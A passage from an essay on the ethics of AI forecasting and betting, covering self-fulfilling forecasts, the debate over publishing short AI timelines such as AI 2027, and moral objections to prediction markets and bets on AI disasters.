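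If a forecast encourages the event instead, the distortion can be much larger. Suppose transformative AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and every 10 points in a forecaster's published estimate add 6 points to that chance by making companies race. A forecast of 25 percent is accurate, because publishing it raises the chance to 25 percent, and its expected penalty is 0.19. If she publishes zero, the chance stays at 10 percent and her expected penalty is only 0.10. She could therefore improve her score by denying something she believes possible. Few people have this much influence alone, but a famous scenario or a large panel might have some.

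People disagree about whether to publish short timelines, meaning forecasts that advanced AI will arrive within a few years. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could lead developers to neglect safety. When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the researcher Saffron Huang argued that making a frightening outcome seem unavoidable would make it more likely. Short timelines can also do harm if they are wrong, because students may abandon useful degrees and the public may ignore a later warning.

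The stated aim of *AI 2027* was to start a debate about how to steer towards a better future, and it offered prizes for alternative scenarios. The case for publishing such forecasts is that governments and workers need time to prepare. Suppressing short timelines would leave the public the last to hear them, since staff at AI companies already discuss them. There is also no reason to consult a forecaster who secretly changes her numbers to influence people.

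That last point seems to rule out shading a forecast, though it doesn't oblige anyone to publish one. James's train passengers may need faith that the others will resist the robbers with them, but someone who publishes odds on the robbery should report what she expects. Forecasters can reduce the harm by stating how they assume people will respond, for example by giving one probability if companies race and another if they agree to limits. They should also make clear when a dated scenario comes earlier than their median forecast, as *AI 2027* did.

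### Betting on disaster

An old objection to betting on disasters is that bettors may cause them. In 1745, after a spate of fraudulent losses, Britain banned people from insuring ships in which they had no financial interest. Clifford's shipowner owned his ship, but the insurance still rewarded him for neglecting it. A market on AI accidents could similarly tempt an engineer to cause one. If the market used Hanson's automatic pricing rule with the liquidity parameter b set at 10,000, someone who bought contracts on an accident priced at 2 percent and then caused it could make about $39,000, or more if the starting price were lower.

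Bets on human extinction give people little incentive to cause it, because nobody could enjoy the winnings. The incentive is a serious problem for smaller disasters that one employee could cause, so organisers should not offer large prizes on those. US law already allows the CFTC to ban event contracts on terrorism, assassination and war if it finds them contrary to the public interest.

Many people find such bets repugnant. In 2003, the Pentagon cancelled a planned market on events in the Middle East after Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked it as a betting parlour for terrorism. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the philosopher Michael Sandel argues that betting on deaths encourages a dehumanising attitude to the people who may die. He allows that a market which saved lives might be justified despite this moral harm, but he wants people to stay aware of the harm. His objection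 applies most strongly to spectators who bet for fun. A translator who bets that AI will destroy her profession is buying something close to insurance and would probably be happy to lose the bet.

Betting also favours people with money. Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit", and a $1,000 stake taxes a student far more heavily than a professor. If journalists listened only to people who bet, they would exclude many of the people an AI disaster would hurt most, as well as people whose religion forbids gambling. Scored forecasts can hold people to account without excluding them, and a donor could also provide stakes for those who can't afford them.

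Tabarrok defends betting on the ground that it discourages careless talk, which matters morally because such talk can also hurt people. Wrongly dismissing an AI system as hype can leave a hospital unprotected, while a false warning that it is dangerous can put people out of work. In a public bet, both sides have to state their terms and accept a result, and the bet need not make anyone hope for harm. If neither side could cause the disaster they are betting on, a modest public bet seems morally better than years of confident statements that nobody checks.
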